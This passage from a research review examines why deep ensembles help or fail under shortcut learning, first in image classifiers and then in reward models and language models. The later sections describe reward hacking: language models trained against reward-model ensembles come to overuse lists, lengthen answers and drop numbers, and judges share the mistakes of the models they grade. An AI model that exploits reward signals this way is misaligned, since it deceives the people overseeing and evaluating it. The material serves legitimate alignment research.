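A vanilla ensemble may not benefit from this hidden variety. If Φᵢ(x) is member i's representation of a picture and wᵢ its final-layer weights for a class, the average score of M members is

(1/M) · [w₁·Φ₁(x) + … + w_M·Φ_M(x)]

Averaging the members' scores applies a linear classifier to their joined representation, with weights already fixed by training. If every member puts 90% of its weight on colour and 10% on shape, so does the average. Averaging probabilities instead of scores changes the arithmetic but not this conclusion. A newly trained final layer could weight shape more heavily, or pick out a feature that only one member represents well.

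The old final layers seem to be a bigger obstacle than averaging. Zhang and Bottou also gave each network its own classifier for the new task and averaged the outputs. How this compared with joining depended on the task, but when they retrained each network fully on the new task, averaging did almost as well as joining. An ensemble can therefore use much of its members' variety by averaging, provided that each member has been trained on labelled examples from the new task. The members of a vanilla ensemble tested on shifted photographs have had no such training, which may be why Abe and colleagues found no effective robustness in ensembles whose members' representations probably differed.

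### Similar outputs, different representations

Language-like models give a more extreme example. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers that differed only in random seed. They trained the models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and identified each city only by a code. To do well, a model had to build something like a map.

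They then trained each model further to report the angle between two lines connecting cities. In each training example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups. The models' losses before this further training were all within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%, so a random ensemble of five would have about a 24% chance of including at least one of them.

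Yang and Park next tried to transfer the ability of one of the best models to two poor ones. Training the poor models to match its internal activations raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%, but training them to match its output probabilities left their accuracy at about 7%, even though their outputs became closer to the good model's. The useful difference was in the internal representation and barely showed in the outputs on ordinary text, so averaging those outputs would probably not have transferred the ability either.

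These models differed in the layout of a map, not in whether they used a simple feature or a complex one. But Yang and Park found a similar effect in two real language models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, that other researchers had trained from several seeds. At the smaller size, copying a strong model's deep layers into a weak one raised accuracy on two-step reasoning questions from 25.6% to 40.3%.

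### When there is nothing to recover

An ensemble's output can therefore ignore complex features that its members have learned to represent. On Waterbirds, single networks that relied mostly on the background for their predictions had still learned a good deal about birds, and an average of such networks would rely mostly on the background too.

In some cases, though, the members have learned almost nothing about the complex feature. In the setting of Shah and colleagues' theorem, the weights on that feature stay close to their random starting values, so a new final layer could extract little more than it could from an untrained network. Networks trained on the joined images of digits and vehicles come close to this when the digit always predicts the label, and Kirichenko and colleagues couldn't decode the vehicles well from them.

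Results conflict on whether networks learn complex features when the simple ones are noisy, and the suggestion about colour and texture depends on this case. With the joined pictures, making the digits wrong 1% of the time was enough to make networks learn the vehicles. In Shah and colleagues' noisy data, the linear feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples, but the networks memorised those examples instead of using the slabs. The results may differ because slabs are harder to learn than vehicles. Fitting a new final layer to Shah and colleagues' networks, on data where only the slabs predict the label, would show whether they had learned anything about the slabs.

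## 2023–2026: Ensembles facing one shortcut or many

Even if each member of an ensemble puts only a little weight on an animal's outline, the ensemble may still give the answer the outline suggests, as long as the members' shortcuts favor different wrong answers. Lin and colleagues built a theory of ensembles on this possibility, predicting that averaging helps when members rely on different shortcuts and does nothing when they all rely on the same one.

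### Two wrong answers whose average is right

Suppose two networks score the photo of the brown dog on the lawn for dog, cow and camel, in that order. The first uses the outline and the background, and gives (0.4, 0.6, 0) because the lawn suggests a cow. The second uses the outline and the fur, and gives (0.4, 0, 0.6) because brown fur suggests a camel. Both are wrong, but their average is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so the ensemble correctly answers "dog".

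The outline contributes 0.4 to the average, the same as in each network. Averaging helps only because it spreads the remaining 0.6 over several animals instead of giving it all to one wrong animal.

The example works only if both networks already use the outline. A network that used only the background would give (0, 1, 0), and one that used only the fur would give (0, 0, 1). Their average would be a tie between two wrong answers. The shortcuts must also point to different animals. If the dog on the lawn had dotted fur, both networks would give (0.4, 0.6, 0), and so would the ensemble.

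This is a different mechanism from the one Shah and colleagues suggested, because here the simple cues cancel out and the shape decides.

### How many shortcuts have to fail together

Lin and colleagues turn the example into a model with three classes, four stable features and six shortcuts. Each of two networks has learned two of the stable features and three of the shortcuts, with no overlap. Apart from a little noise, each feature adds one point to the score of one class. For stable features, this is always the right class. On shifted data, each shortcut breaks with probability p, independently of the others. A broken shortcut adds its point to one of the three classes at random, while an unbroken one adds it to the right class. Any given shortcut therefore adds its point to the right class with probability 1 − 2p/3 and to each wrong class with probability p/3. With p = 0.9, these probabilities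 are 40% and 30%.

In a single network, the right class starts with two points from the stable features. It loses if all three shortcuts suggest the same wrong class, which has a probability of 2 × 0.3³, or 5.4%. If two shortcuts suggest one wrong class and the third suggests the other, there is a tie at two points each and the noise decides. This has a probability of 2 × 3 × 0.3³, or 16.2%, and the network gets half of those cases wrong. Its accuracy is therefore

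100% − 5.4% − 8.1% = 86.5%

The main text of the paper gives a different formula, 1 − p³/9, which comes to 91.9%. But the proof in the appendix gives 1 − 5p³/27, or 86.5%, and a simulation by Lin and colleagues gave 86.6%. Forgetting that any of the three shortcuts can be the odd one out in a tie produces the formula in the main text.

With two networks, the right class starts with four points, so it loses outright only if at least five of the six shortcuts suggest the same wrong class. Counting the ties as well, the ensemble's accuracy is

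1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729

or 97.3% at p = 0.9.

The ensemble's whole improvement comes from shortcuts that its members don't share, even though it also has more stable features than either member. If both networks had learned the same two stable features, each would count twice, and the right class would still start with four points. If they had also learned the same three shortcuts, the average would be identical to each network, and accuracy would stay at 86.5%. With one shortcut in common, it would be 94.6%. A single network that had learned all ten features would also score 97.3%, so the model gives no reason to prefer several networks to one that uses more features.

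For larger numbers of features, Lin and colleagues derive an approximation. If each of two networks learns v stable features and s shortcuts, and they share c of the shortcuts, accuracy rises with the ratio

[2v + 2s(1 − p)] / √(2s + 2c)

The numerator is the right class's average lead over a wrong one, and the denominator reflects how much that lead varies. With v = 5, s = 20 and p = 0.9, the ratio is 2.21 if the networks share no shortcuts and 1.57, the same as for one network, if they share all of them. The number of shared shortcuts plays the same role here as the correlation r in the formula for the variance of an average.

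Ramé and colleagues expected averaging to do little when the relation between a feature and the label changes, as it does when a shortcut breaks. The two theories are still compatible. If different seeds lead to different shortcuts, the average over all seeds combines many shortcuts and is often right, so much of a single network's error is variance, whereas the error is bias if every seed leads to the same shortcut.

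The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that shortcuts break independently. When a camel moves from the desert to a farm, the sand, the light and the vegetation all change together. If the shortcuts in the model always suggested the same class as one another, they would outvote the stable features whenever they were wrong, by three points to two in a single network and by six to four in the ensemble. Both would be right only 40% of the time at p = 0.9.

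In this theory, averaging can also hurt if one member is much weaker. Lin and colleagues calculate a case where one network has learned five stable features and the other none, and the ensemble does worse than the better network. Jain and colleagues had already seen this when they averaged an edge network with a texture network that relied on a colour tint.

### Thirty-two colours or one

To test the theory, Lin and colleagues added 32 coloured patches to pictures of handwritten digits. Each patch had its own code matching colours to digits, so the first patch might be white for every 5 and the second yellow. In training, each patch's colour identified the digit perfectly. In the test, each patch had a probability p of taking one of the ten colours at random. In a second dataset, all 32 patches in a picture had the same colour, so there was only one shortcut.

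The ensembles averaged up to 16 small fully connected networks that differed in their starting weights. The table gives accuracy on the shifted test pictures. The last row, which is not from the paper, shows what a predictor would score if it used only the colour.

| Networks averaged | 32 shortcuts, p = 0.7 | 32 shortcuts, p = 0.8 | 32 shortcuts, p = 0.9 | One shortcut, p = 0.7 | One shortcut, p = 0.8 | One shortcut, p = 0.9 |
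|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 49.3% | 26.7% | 37.4% | 27.9% | 19.3% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 56.0% | 29.9% | 37.3% | 27.8% | 19.2% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 62.0% | 32.7% | 37.4% | 27.8% | 19.2% |
| 8 | 85.6% | 63.5% | 33.7% | 37.3% | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.9% | 34.5% | 37.4% | 27.8% | 19.2% |
| Colour alone (calculated here) | – | – | – | 37.0% | 28.0% | 19.0% |

With one shortcut, the colour is right if it has not broken, or if it has broken and happens to land on the right one of the ten colours. The probability of this is

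1 − p + p/10

which is 0.2 + 0.08 = 28% at p = 0.8. One network scored 27.9% and sixteen scored 27.8%. Lin and colleagues tested nine values of p from 0.1 to 0.9, and the average of two networks was always within half a point of this formula. The networks and their ensemble therefore appear to have ignored the shape of the digit. Accuracy alone can't rule out that shape slightly affected the scores without changing the answers. Still, the result agrees with the noisy slab data of Shah and colleagues, where averaging also achieved nothing.

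With 32 shortcuts and p = 0.8, an ensemble of sixteen networks was 15.5 percentage points more accurate than a single network. Colour alone could explain the whole gain, so it isn't evidence that the ensemble had started to use the digit's shape. At p = 0.8, an average of nine of the 32 patches indicate the right digit, while between two and three indicate each wrong digit. By a rough calculation, a predictor that only counted patches would be right almost 90% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the ensemble. Scrambling the digits while leaving the patches unchanged would show whether shape contributed, but Lin and colleagues report no such test.

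Blacking out patches one at a time showed which ones affected each network's predictions. The two networks relied on different patches, and their average relied on more patches than either. So the seed can determine which shortcuts a network uses, at least when there are many equally simple ones.

This experiment comes closer than the slab experiments to what Shah and colleagues described. The members use different simple features, the features are unreliable at test time, and averaging improves the predictions. The main difference is that the training data had no noise, since each patch predicted the label perfectly. Each member also combines several patches on its own, since a single network scored 49.3% with 32 shortcuts and only 27.9% with one shortcut. Adding more networks soon helps little. Going from eight to sixteen added 1.3 points at p = 0.8, possibly because most networks favour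 some of the same patches.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

Lin and colleagues also offer evidence from photographs, but it involves a different kind of average. Weight averaging takes the weights θ₁ to θ_M of several networks and builds one new network from

θ = (1/M) · (θ₁ + … + θ_M)

Averaging the weights of M networks produces a single network, so each prediction takes one forward pass instead of the M that a vanilla ensemble needs. Weight averaging usually fails for networks trained from separate random starts, partly because different hidden units can learn the same feature in different networks. If unit 5 detects wheels in one network and headlights in another, the averaged unit may detect neither properly.

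DiWA, the method of Ramé and colleagues, avoids this by starting every training run from the same pre-trained network and varying settings such as the learning rate only mildly. The weights then stay close enough that a network with the averaged weights behaves much like an average of the networks' predictions. Ramé and colleagues tested both kinds of average on five collections of photographs and drawings in which the test pictures mostly differ from the training pictures in appearance. Mean accuracy was 64.6% for one network, 67.1% for the averaged predictions of 20 networks, and 66.8% for a network with their averaged weights. On PACS, one of the five collections, averaging predictions raised accuracy from 85.5% to 88.0%. Teney and colleagues had found no gain from ordinary averaging on PACS, but their ensemble members were small classifiers that shared one feature extractor.

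Averaging networks' predictions or weights did not help when a single colour shortcut reversed. Ramé and colleagues tested both methods on coloured digits, where a predictor that followed colour would have been right about 10% of the time. One network scored 10.3%, the averaged predictions of 20 networks scored 9.9%, and a network with their averaged weights scored 10.6%. A single network chosen using test pictures scored 21.5%, so some of the networks made a little use of the digit, but the averaged predictions still scored 9.9%. The networks shared a starting point and differed in training settings, so they don't quite form a vanilla ensemble. The lack of any gain is more striking because the different settings should have added variety.

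Lin and colleagues' evidence from photographs comes from the picture-and-text model CLIP. An existing method averages CLIP's weights with those of a copy trained further on ImageNet. On five shifted versions of ImageNet, the original scored an average of 58.1%, the copy 53.8%, and the weight-averaged model 63.0%. The weight-averaged model got many pictures right that both of the others had got wrong, like the brown dog on the lawn. The original and the copy were both right and the weight-averaged model wrong on only about 0.5% of pictures. Heatmaps for some examples suggest that the two models relied on different parts of the picture.

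This shows that two wrong answers often average to a right one on real photographs, but it doesn't show that different shortcuts are the reason. Two networks that both judged an animal by a blurred outline could also make different mistakes, one leaning towards a cow and the other towards a camel, and still average to the right answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much a model relies on stable features or shortcuts in real data. The two models were also trained on different datasets by different methods, so they probably differ much more than networks trained from different seeds.

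In this work, averaging was less effective when one model was far more confident than the other, a finding that does apply to vanilla ensembles. On photographs chosen because an ordinary classifier had failed on them, the ImageNet-trained copy was right 37% of the time but had an average confidence above 70%, so its wrong answers often dominated the average. Training the copy in ways that limit overconfidence raised the average score on the shifted datasets from 63.0% to 64.9%. Members that differ only in seed usually have similar overall confidence, but a shortcut can still give some of them high confidence in a wrong answer.

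Lin and colleagues also explain why averaging weights sometimes works better than averaging predictions. In their model, when predictions are averaged, a feature that both networks have learned counts twice as much as a feature that only one has learned. When weights are averaged, it counts four times as much, because both the part of the network that extracts the feature and the part that uses it are doubled. The extra emphasis helps if the shared features are mostly stable and hurts if they are mostly shortcuts. They conjecture that stable features are shared more often, because there are few of them and many shortcuts.

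### Backgrounds that are hard to memorise

In all these tests on digits, the shortcut was very easy to learn. Hidayat (2026) varied its difficulty in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Each picture showed a handwritten digit as a black silhouette on a small photograph. Each of the ten digits had its own set of N photographs, which no other digit used in training, so a network could identify the digit by recognising the background. To use this shortcut, it had to memorise ten backgrounds when N = 1 and 640 when N = 64.

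Hidayat then ran two tests on the networks. One reassigned the sets of backgrounds among the digits, so that the photographs that had gone with 3 might now appear behind 7. The other used new backgrounds. The main experiments used small convolutional networks with about 62,000 weights, trained to minimise squared error. Each result is the mean of 20 runs, covering five versions of the dataset. Hidayat gives the cross-entropy results at N = 8 as differences from the squared-error results, and the table converts them into accuracies.

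| Backgrounds per digit | Training loss | Test backgrounds | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Squared error | Reassigned | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | Squared error | New | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| 8 | Squared error | Reassigned | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| 8 | Cross-entropy | Reassigned | 38.2% | 37.3% |

The largest gain on reassigned backgrounds was 17.1 points, at N = 8 (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8). Most of it came from adding the second network. With very few backgrounds, the networks followed the background almost every time, and averaging barely helped. With 32 or more per digit, a single network was already right on over 91% of pictures, which left little room for improvement. Accuracy on pictures with the usual backgrounds was high throughout, so the gain at N = 8 differs from the gains of the ensembles that Abe and colleagues tested, which had no effective robustness.

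The gain depended heavily on the training loss. With cross-entropy loss, eight networks did no better than one at N = 8. The largest gain with this loss was 5.3 points, at N = 16, and the lower end of its confidence interval was 0.3. Most image classifiers in practical use are trained with cross-entropy, so the cross-entropy results are probably the better guide to them.

Hidayat also compared two networks of 175,000 weights each with one deeper network of 369,000. At N = 16, the single network was 25.4 points more accurate on reassigned backgrounds, though the confidence interval was wide, from 7.4 to 42.5. Hidayat excluded runs that failed to learn the training task, which removed six of the 20 results for the smaller design at N = 16 and one of the ten for the larger.

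Larger networks were not consistently better or worse, however. At N = 8, single networks scored 71.3% with 62,000 weights, 13.0% with 175,000 and 26.6% with 369,000. Hidayat suggests that bigger networks can memorise more backgrounds and so rely on them for longer. That fits the drop from the smallest network to the other two but doesn't explain why the largest did better than the middle one. The smallest network also had a different architecture. Still, the comparison shows that a vanilla ensemble isn't always the best use of a given number of weights.

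### What the background-following rate leaves open

Hidayat also measured how often a prediction matched the digit paired with the image's background in training, because accuracy can rise without reliance on the background falling. At N = 8, this rate fell from 26.9% for a single network to 16.3% for an ensemble of eight.

The 16.3% of answers that followed the background overstates how often the background misled the ensemble. The ensemble was also correct on 88.4% of pictures, and the two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 4.7% of its answers were correct and also matched the background. This can happen only if the reassignment left some digits with their own backgrounds, which a random reassignment does for one digit in ten on average. If that was the share here, and the networks got those pictures right, the background misled one network on about 17% of all pictures and the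 ensemble on about 6%. Other errors would have fallen from about 12% to about 5%. On these assumptions, averaging removed other mistakes about as effectively as those caused by the background.

Hidayat points out that the rate describes only the averaged prediction, so it doesn't show whether individual members relied less on the background or their errors cancelled out. If an ensemble of ten never follows the background, it may be that no member ever followed it, that three members always followed it and the other seven outvoted them, or that each member followed it on a different 30% of the pictures.

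Averaging doesn't change the members, and Hidayat trained them all in the same way, so the single networks in the comparison are a fair sample of the ensemble's members. Some cancelling must therefore have taken place. It is unclear whether a few members relied on the background much more than the rest, or whether all relied on it to a similar degree but were misled on different pictures. Measuring the rate for each member would help answer this. Hidayat found that the choice of members affected accuracy most at the intermediate values of N, where averaging also helped most. This suggests that some seeds led to more reliance on the background than others.

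### Is the digit still the complex feature?

The effect of averaging depends on how easy the shortcuts are to learn compared with the stable feature and with one another. If one shortcut is far easier to learn than anything else, every member relies on it and averaging does nothing, as with the single colour. If many shortcuts are equally easy, members use different ones and averaging helps, perhaps without any of them using shape. If the shortcut is hard enough that members also learn the stable feature, averaging can help the ensemble use it, as in Hidayat's results at N = 8.

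Those results can be explained without an ensemble using a complex feature, because the background is no longer simple at N = 8. To rely on it, a network has to memorise 80 photographs, while the rule for recognising digits stays the same whatever N is. In the compression account of Marty and colleagues, each added background lengthens the description of the shortcut, and at some N the digit rule becomes the shorter one. A network that then uses the digit is following its simplicity bias. When Hidayat removed the backgrounds altogether, a single network recognised about 94% of the digits, so the digit was never very hard to learn.

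The two features are probably about equally complex over the range of N where averaging helped. Networks trained from different seeds could then learn different mixtures of digit and background, much as they learned different slabs when the slabs were equally complex. This supports the idea that ensembles combine features of similar complexity, but it doesn't show that they recover a feature much more complex than the ones their members rely on.

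The results at N = 4, however, suggest that these ensembles do not simply ignore the digit. Eight networks were right on 42.1% of pictures when the backgrounds were reassigned, but on 67.6% when the backgrounds were new. Guessing would give 10%, and a new background contains no information about the digit, so the members must have learned to read digits fairly well. A familiar background often overrode what they had learned. An ensemble can therefore seem to ignore a complex feature when the test makes the shortcut misleading, yet clearly use that feature when the test removes the shortcut.

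Hidayat did not test natural photographs, where nobody can set the difficulty of a shortcut so precisely. When Pagliardini and colleagues averaged two ordinary networks on Waterbirds, it made no difference. This may be because both networks relied on the background to a similar extent and so misread the same birds.

### Unequal gains across groups of people

If averaging helps most where members rely on different features, it may help with some kinds of images more than others. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, tested whether it helps some groups of people more than others. They trained 1,000 networks on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, and compared vanilla ensembles of ten with their individual members.

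The ensembles were better overall on every task, but the gap between groups often widened. In one task, networks judged whether a person was at least 40 years old. Averaging raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, but the difference between how often men and women were predicted to be in the target age class also grew by 2.2 points. Among people who belonged to that class, the ensemble recognised more of the men than a single network did, but no more of the women. Women still benefited because the ensemble wrongly put fewer of them in the class.

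The pattern was similar when the same networks were tested on faces from a different collection. Averaging raised accuracy at predicting age by 1.5 points and widened the difference in predictions between men and women by 1.7 points. On chest X-rays, both the benefit of averaging and the changes in the gaps were smaller. Some gaps narrowed. When the networks predicted gender, for instance, the difference between age groups in how often they recognised the target gender fell by 0.7 points. Averaging changed the gaps mainly in tasks where single networks already had sizeable ones.

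Schweighofer and colleagues trace the effect to disagreement between members. For each picture, they measure disagreement as the logarithm of the ensemble's probability for the correct class minus the average of the members' logarithms. If two members both give the correct class 0.9, the result is zero. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.3, the ensemble gives 0.6 and the result is 0.14. Members disagreed clearly more about one group than the other in the tasks where averaging changed the gap between groups, and about equally in the tasks where it didn't.

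To test this explanation, they made pictures by joining two photographs of clothing, one above the other, and trained networks to tell T-shirts from shirts. In one group of pictures, both halves were the same photograph, while in the other they were different photographs of the same kind of garment. Averaging improved accuracy only for the second group, where one member could rely on the top half and another on the bottom half. In a second experiment, they filled one half with random noise and gradually blended in another photograph of the same kind of garment. As this photograph became clearer, the members disagreed more and averaging helped more.

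This is good causal evidence that averaging helps more when pictures contain several separate sources of information. It fits Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view theory and Lin and colleagues' account equally well. It provides little evidence about complexity, because both halves of a picture contain the same kind of feature. For faces and X-rays, the researchers measured how much ensemble members disagreed but not which features they used. Members may disagree more about one group because they rely on different shortcuts for it, or because they use the same features less consistently.

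Ko and colleagues reported in 2023 that deep ensembles only benefit disadvantaged groups. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, that study mostly defined groups as the classes that networks recognised best and worst, and compared only accuracy. An ensemble can improve accuracy for every group while widening the gap in how often it recognises members of each group.

Users of an ensemble can reduce such differences without retraining by choosing a separate decision threshold for each group. In the age task, this returned the gap between men and women to that of a single network, while the ensemble kept its higher accuracy. The method worked well because the ensemble's probabilities were better calibrated than its members'. A single network had about the same accuracy at any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8, and its best threshold varied between training runs. The ensemble had a clear best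 threshold for each group, which changed little between runs.

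## 2023–2026: Shared errors in ensembles of reward models and language models

Text also contains shortcuts, such as length and list formatting, which are common in good answers but don't make an answer correct. Language models are useful for studying these shortcuts in ensembles because they learn in two stages, pre-training on a large body of text and then fine-tuning on a particular task. Ensemble members can differ from pre-training onward or only in fine-tuning, so researchers can compare how much each kind of difference helps.

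### Why reward models expose their shortcuts

A reward model is a network trained to score answers as people would. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person preferred. If the model gives the two answers scores r₁ and r₂, the usual method takes the probability that people prefer the first to be

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

so a lead of one point means 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made.

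Developers then use the scores to improve a second model, which writes answers. In best-of-n selection, this model writes n answers and developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the writing model's weights so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

Picking the best-scoring of many answers and training with reinforcement learning both favour answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model adds a point for any list. This seldom changes which of two ordinary answers scores higher, because few answers contain lists. But the best-scoring of 64 answers is much more likely to contain one, and reinforcement learning can train a language model to put a list in almost every answer. When the score keeps rising while quality falls, researchers call it over-optimisation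 or reward hacking.

### Five pre-trainings and five fine-tunings

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles prevent reward hacking. They pre-trained the language model T5 from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy with five more seeds, giving 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, continuing a helpful dialogue, and writing factually consistent news summaries. The five members of a pre-train ensemble have different pre-training seeds, while the members of a fine-tune ensemble share one pre-trained network and differ only in fine-tuning seed.

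The 25 largest reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary pairs of summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more in how they scored the outputs chosen by best-of-64 selection. The reward model used for the selection gave these outputs an average score of 2.88, compared with 2.63 from reward models with the same pre-training and 2.35 from those with a different pre-training. Models with the same pre-training therefore revealed only about half of the overestimate that separately pre-trained models did.

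The table shows how often the selected answer beat an unselected one, according to a larger reward model. The ensembles averaged their members' scores.

| Task and size of reward model | One reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pre-train ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million weights | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
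| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, the lowest score, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The choice made little difference, and the plain mean usually performed best or close to it.

The larger reward model was trained on the same human choices as the ensemble members, so it could share their errors. As a check, the researchers used a separate language model, PaLM 2, to compare answers. Both kinds of ensemble again did better than single reward models, but the advantage of varying the pre-training was statistically clear only for summaries.

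Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensembles. Using the smallest reward models on the dialogue task, the researchers reduced the drift penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 and then to 0.025. When training used one reward model, the quality score from the larger reward model fell from 1.43 to 1.03 and then to −0.35. With a fine-tune ensemble, it stayed at 1.50 and then fell to 0.04. With a pre-train ensemble, it rose from 1.51 to 1.75 and then fell to 1.22. Varying the pre-training thus delayed and reduced over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

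### Lists, length and missing numbers

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how the answers had changed. In the dialogue data, about 8% of preferred and rejected answers alike contained lists. After reinforcement learning, the share was about 50% with three of the five reward models in a pre-train ensemble, and also with the ensemble itself. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. News summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, probably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that can be wrong. Neither kind of ensemble helped much on news summaries.

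These flaws seem to have different origins. People had slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, so the members could all have learned that shortcut from the labels. But the labelers had shown no preference for lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves answers far from the training examples, where the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Members that were pre-trained separately therefore still shared shortcuts. Averaging could not remove a preference that most members shared, just as it could not remove the single colour shortcut in the tests on digits. Length and list format are probably easy for a network to detect, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not measure the complexity of any feature or test whether the ensembles ignored harder ones, such as whether an argument is sound.

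Response length still biases the scores of newer reward models. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a correction in which a small extra model estimates how much of a score comes from length alone.

### Why another study was more optimistic

Two months earlier, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that ensembles could practically eliminate over-optimisation. Each ensemble's five members started from the same pre-trained network, so they formed a fine-tune ensemble. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion weights, instead of people, labelled the training pairs and later scored the results. In some experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement.

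The study compared three ways of combining reward models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between members. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with flipped ones. The mean still led to over-optimisation with flipped labels, but the other two, more cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for drifting from the initial model to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final answers worse.

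Cautious scoring rules can help when ensemble members disagree, but not when they all make the same error. Suppose a worthless answer deserves a score of 0, but one member gives it 5 and the other four give it 0. The mean is 1, so averaging rewards the answer. The lowest score is 0. The variance is 4, so subtracting half of it from the mean gives −1. Neither of these two cautious rules rewards the answer. If all five members instead give it 2 because it contains a list, the variance is zero and all three rules give 2.

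Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, state this generally. Suppose each of J members makes an error c + u, where c is the same for all members and u is independent for each. By the variance formula for an average, adding members shrinks the effect of u but not of c. The expected disagreement between members is

((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

which does not contain c at all. The members' scores alone therefore can't reveal a shared error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a matching result for the model that writes the answers: as the ensemble grows, the writing model approaches the one that best fits the members' average preference, including any bias they share.

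The two studies from 2023 both found that fine-tune ensembles usually beat single reward models, but they measured success differently. Coste and colleagues let the gold model define what counted as a good answer, so their experiments could detect where members departed from the gold model but not flaws that they shared with it. If the gold model overrated lists, for example, members that learned to overrate them too counted as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues used human choices and inspected the answers, so they could find flaws that every reward model shared.

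### How much of the difference starts in pre-training

Eisenstein and colleagues give good evidence that separately pre-trained members share fewer errors. Their pre-trained networks also saw different samples of text, because none was trained on the whole collection, so the benefit may not come from the starting weights alone. The evidence also doesn't prove that the members used different features, since averaging can cancel differences in how they used the same ones.

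Yang and Park found a similar pattern in the small transformers they trained on distances between cities. They fine-tuned seven of the pre-trained models fourteen times each, changing only the order of the fine-tuning data. Models that generalised well or poorly did so consistently, and only those near the boundary between the two varied much. The best pre-training runs also depended on a particular combination of starting weights and data order, and changing either one meant the results were no longer reliably good.

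Pre-training doesn't fully determine a model's errors. The hundred BERT copies of McCoy and colleagues shared their pre-trained weights, yet some relied on a word-overlap shortcut far more often than others. Pre-training seeds may also matter little on ordinary tests. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty pre-training runs at five model sizes and found that training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outliers.

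Reward models trained on the same preference data can have different preferences if they are built on different pre-trained models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of language models. They used them to score every possible one-word reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama version scored "Freedom" and its variants highest, while the Gemma version favored "Love".

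In their own training runs, Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 human comparisons to remove most of the difference between the two families. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training. Averaging across families might cancel some of these biases, but it can't cancel a bias they all share.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that using judges from different model families did not prevent over-optimisation. The study trained a model to solve maths problems and rewarded it with the average judgment of four models, including the one being trained. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

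### Different language models, the same wrong answers

Researchers have also measured how often language models from different developers make the same mistakes. These models differ in architecture, size and training data, while the members of a vanilla ensemble differ only in their random seed. If even these models share many errors, changing only the seed is unlikely to make errors independent.

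Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 42.3% among 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 12.7% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, with 71 models, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

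Models should be expected to choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessers would, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models was right, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

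Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted the error-consistency score that Geirhos and colleagues had used for image classifiers. The adapted score, CAPA, corrects for chance in the same way but counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. It also defines observed agreement as the chance that two models give the same answer if each draws one from its own probabilities. Suppose two fully confident models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. Chance agreement is 0.49 for right answers plus 0.09/3 for wrong ones, or 0.52. If both are right on 60% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 15%, observed agreement is 0.75 and CAPA is (0.75 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.48. If their wrong answers never match, CAPA falls to 0.17. The older score is 0.52 in both cases.

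Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more accurate models still made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge can therefore make the same mistakes as the model it grades, even when the two come from different developers.

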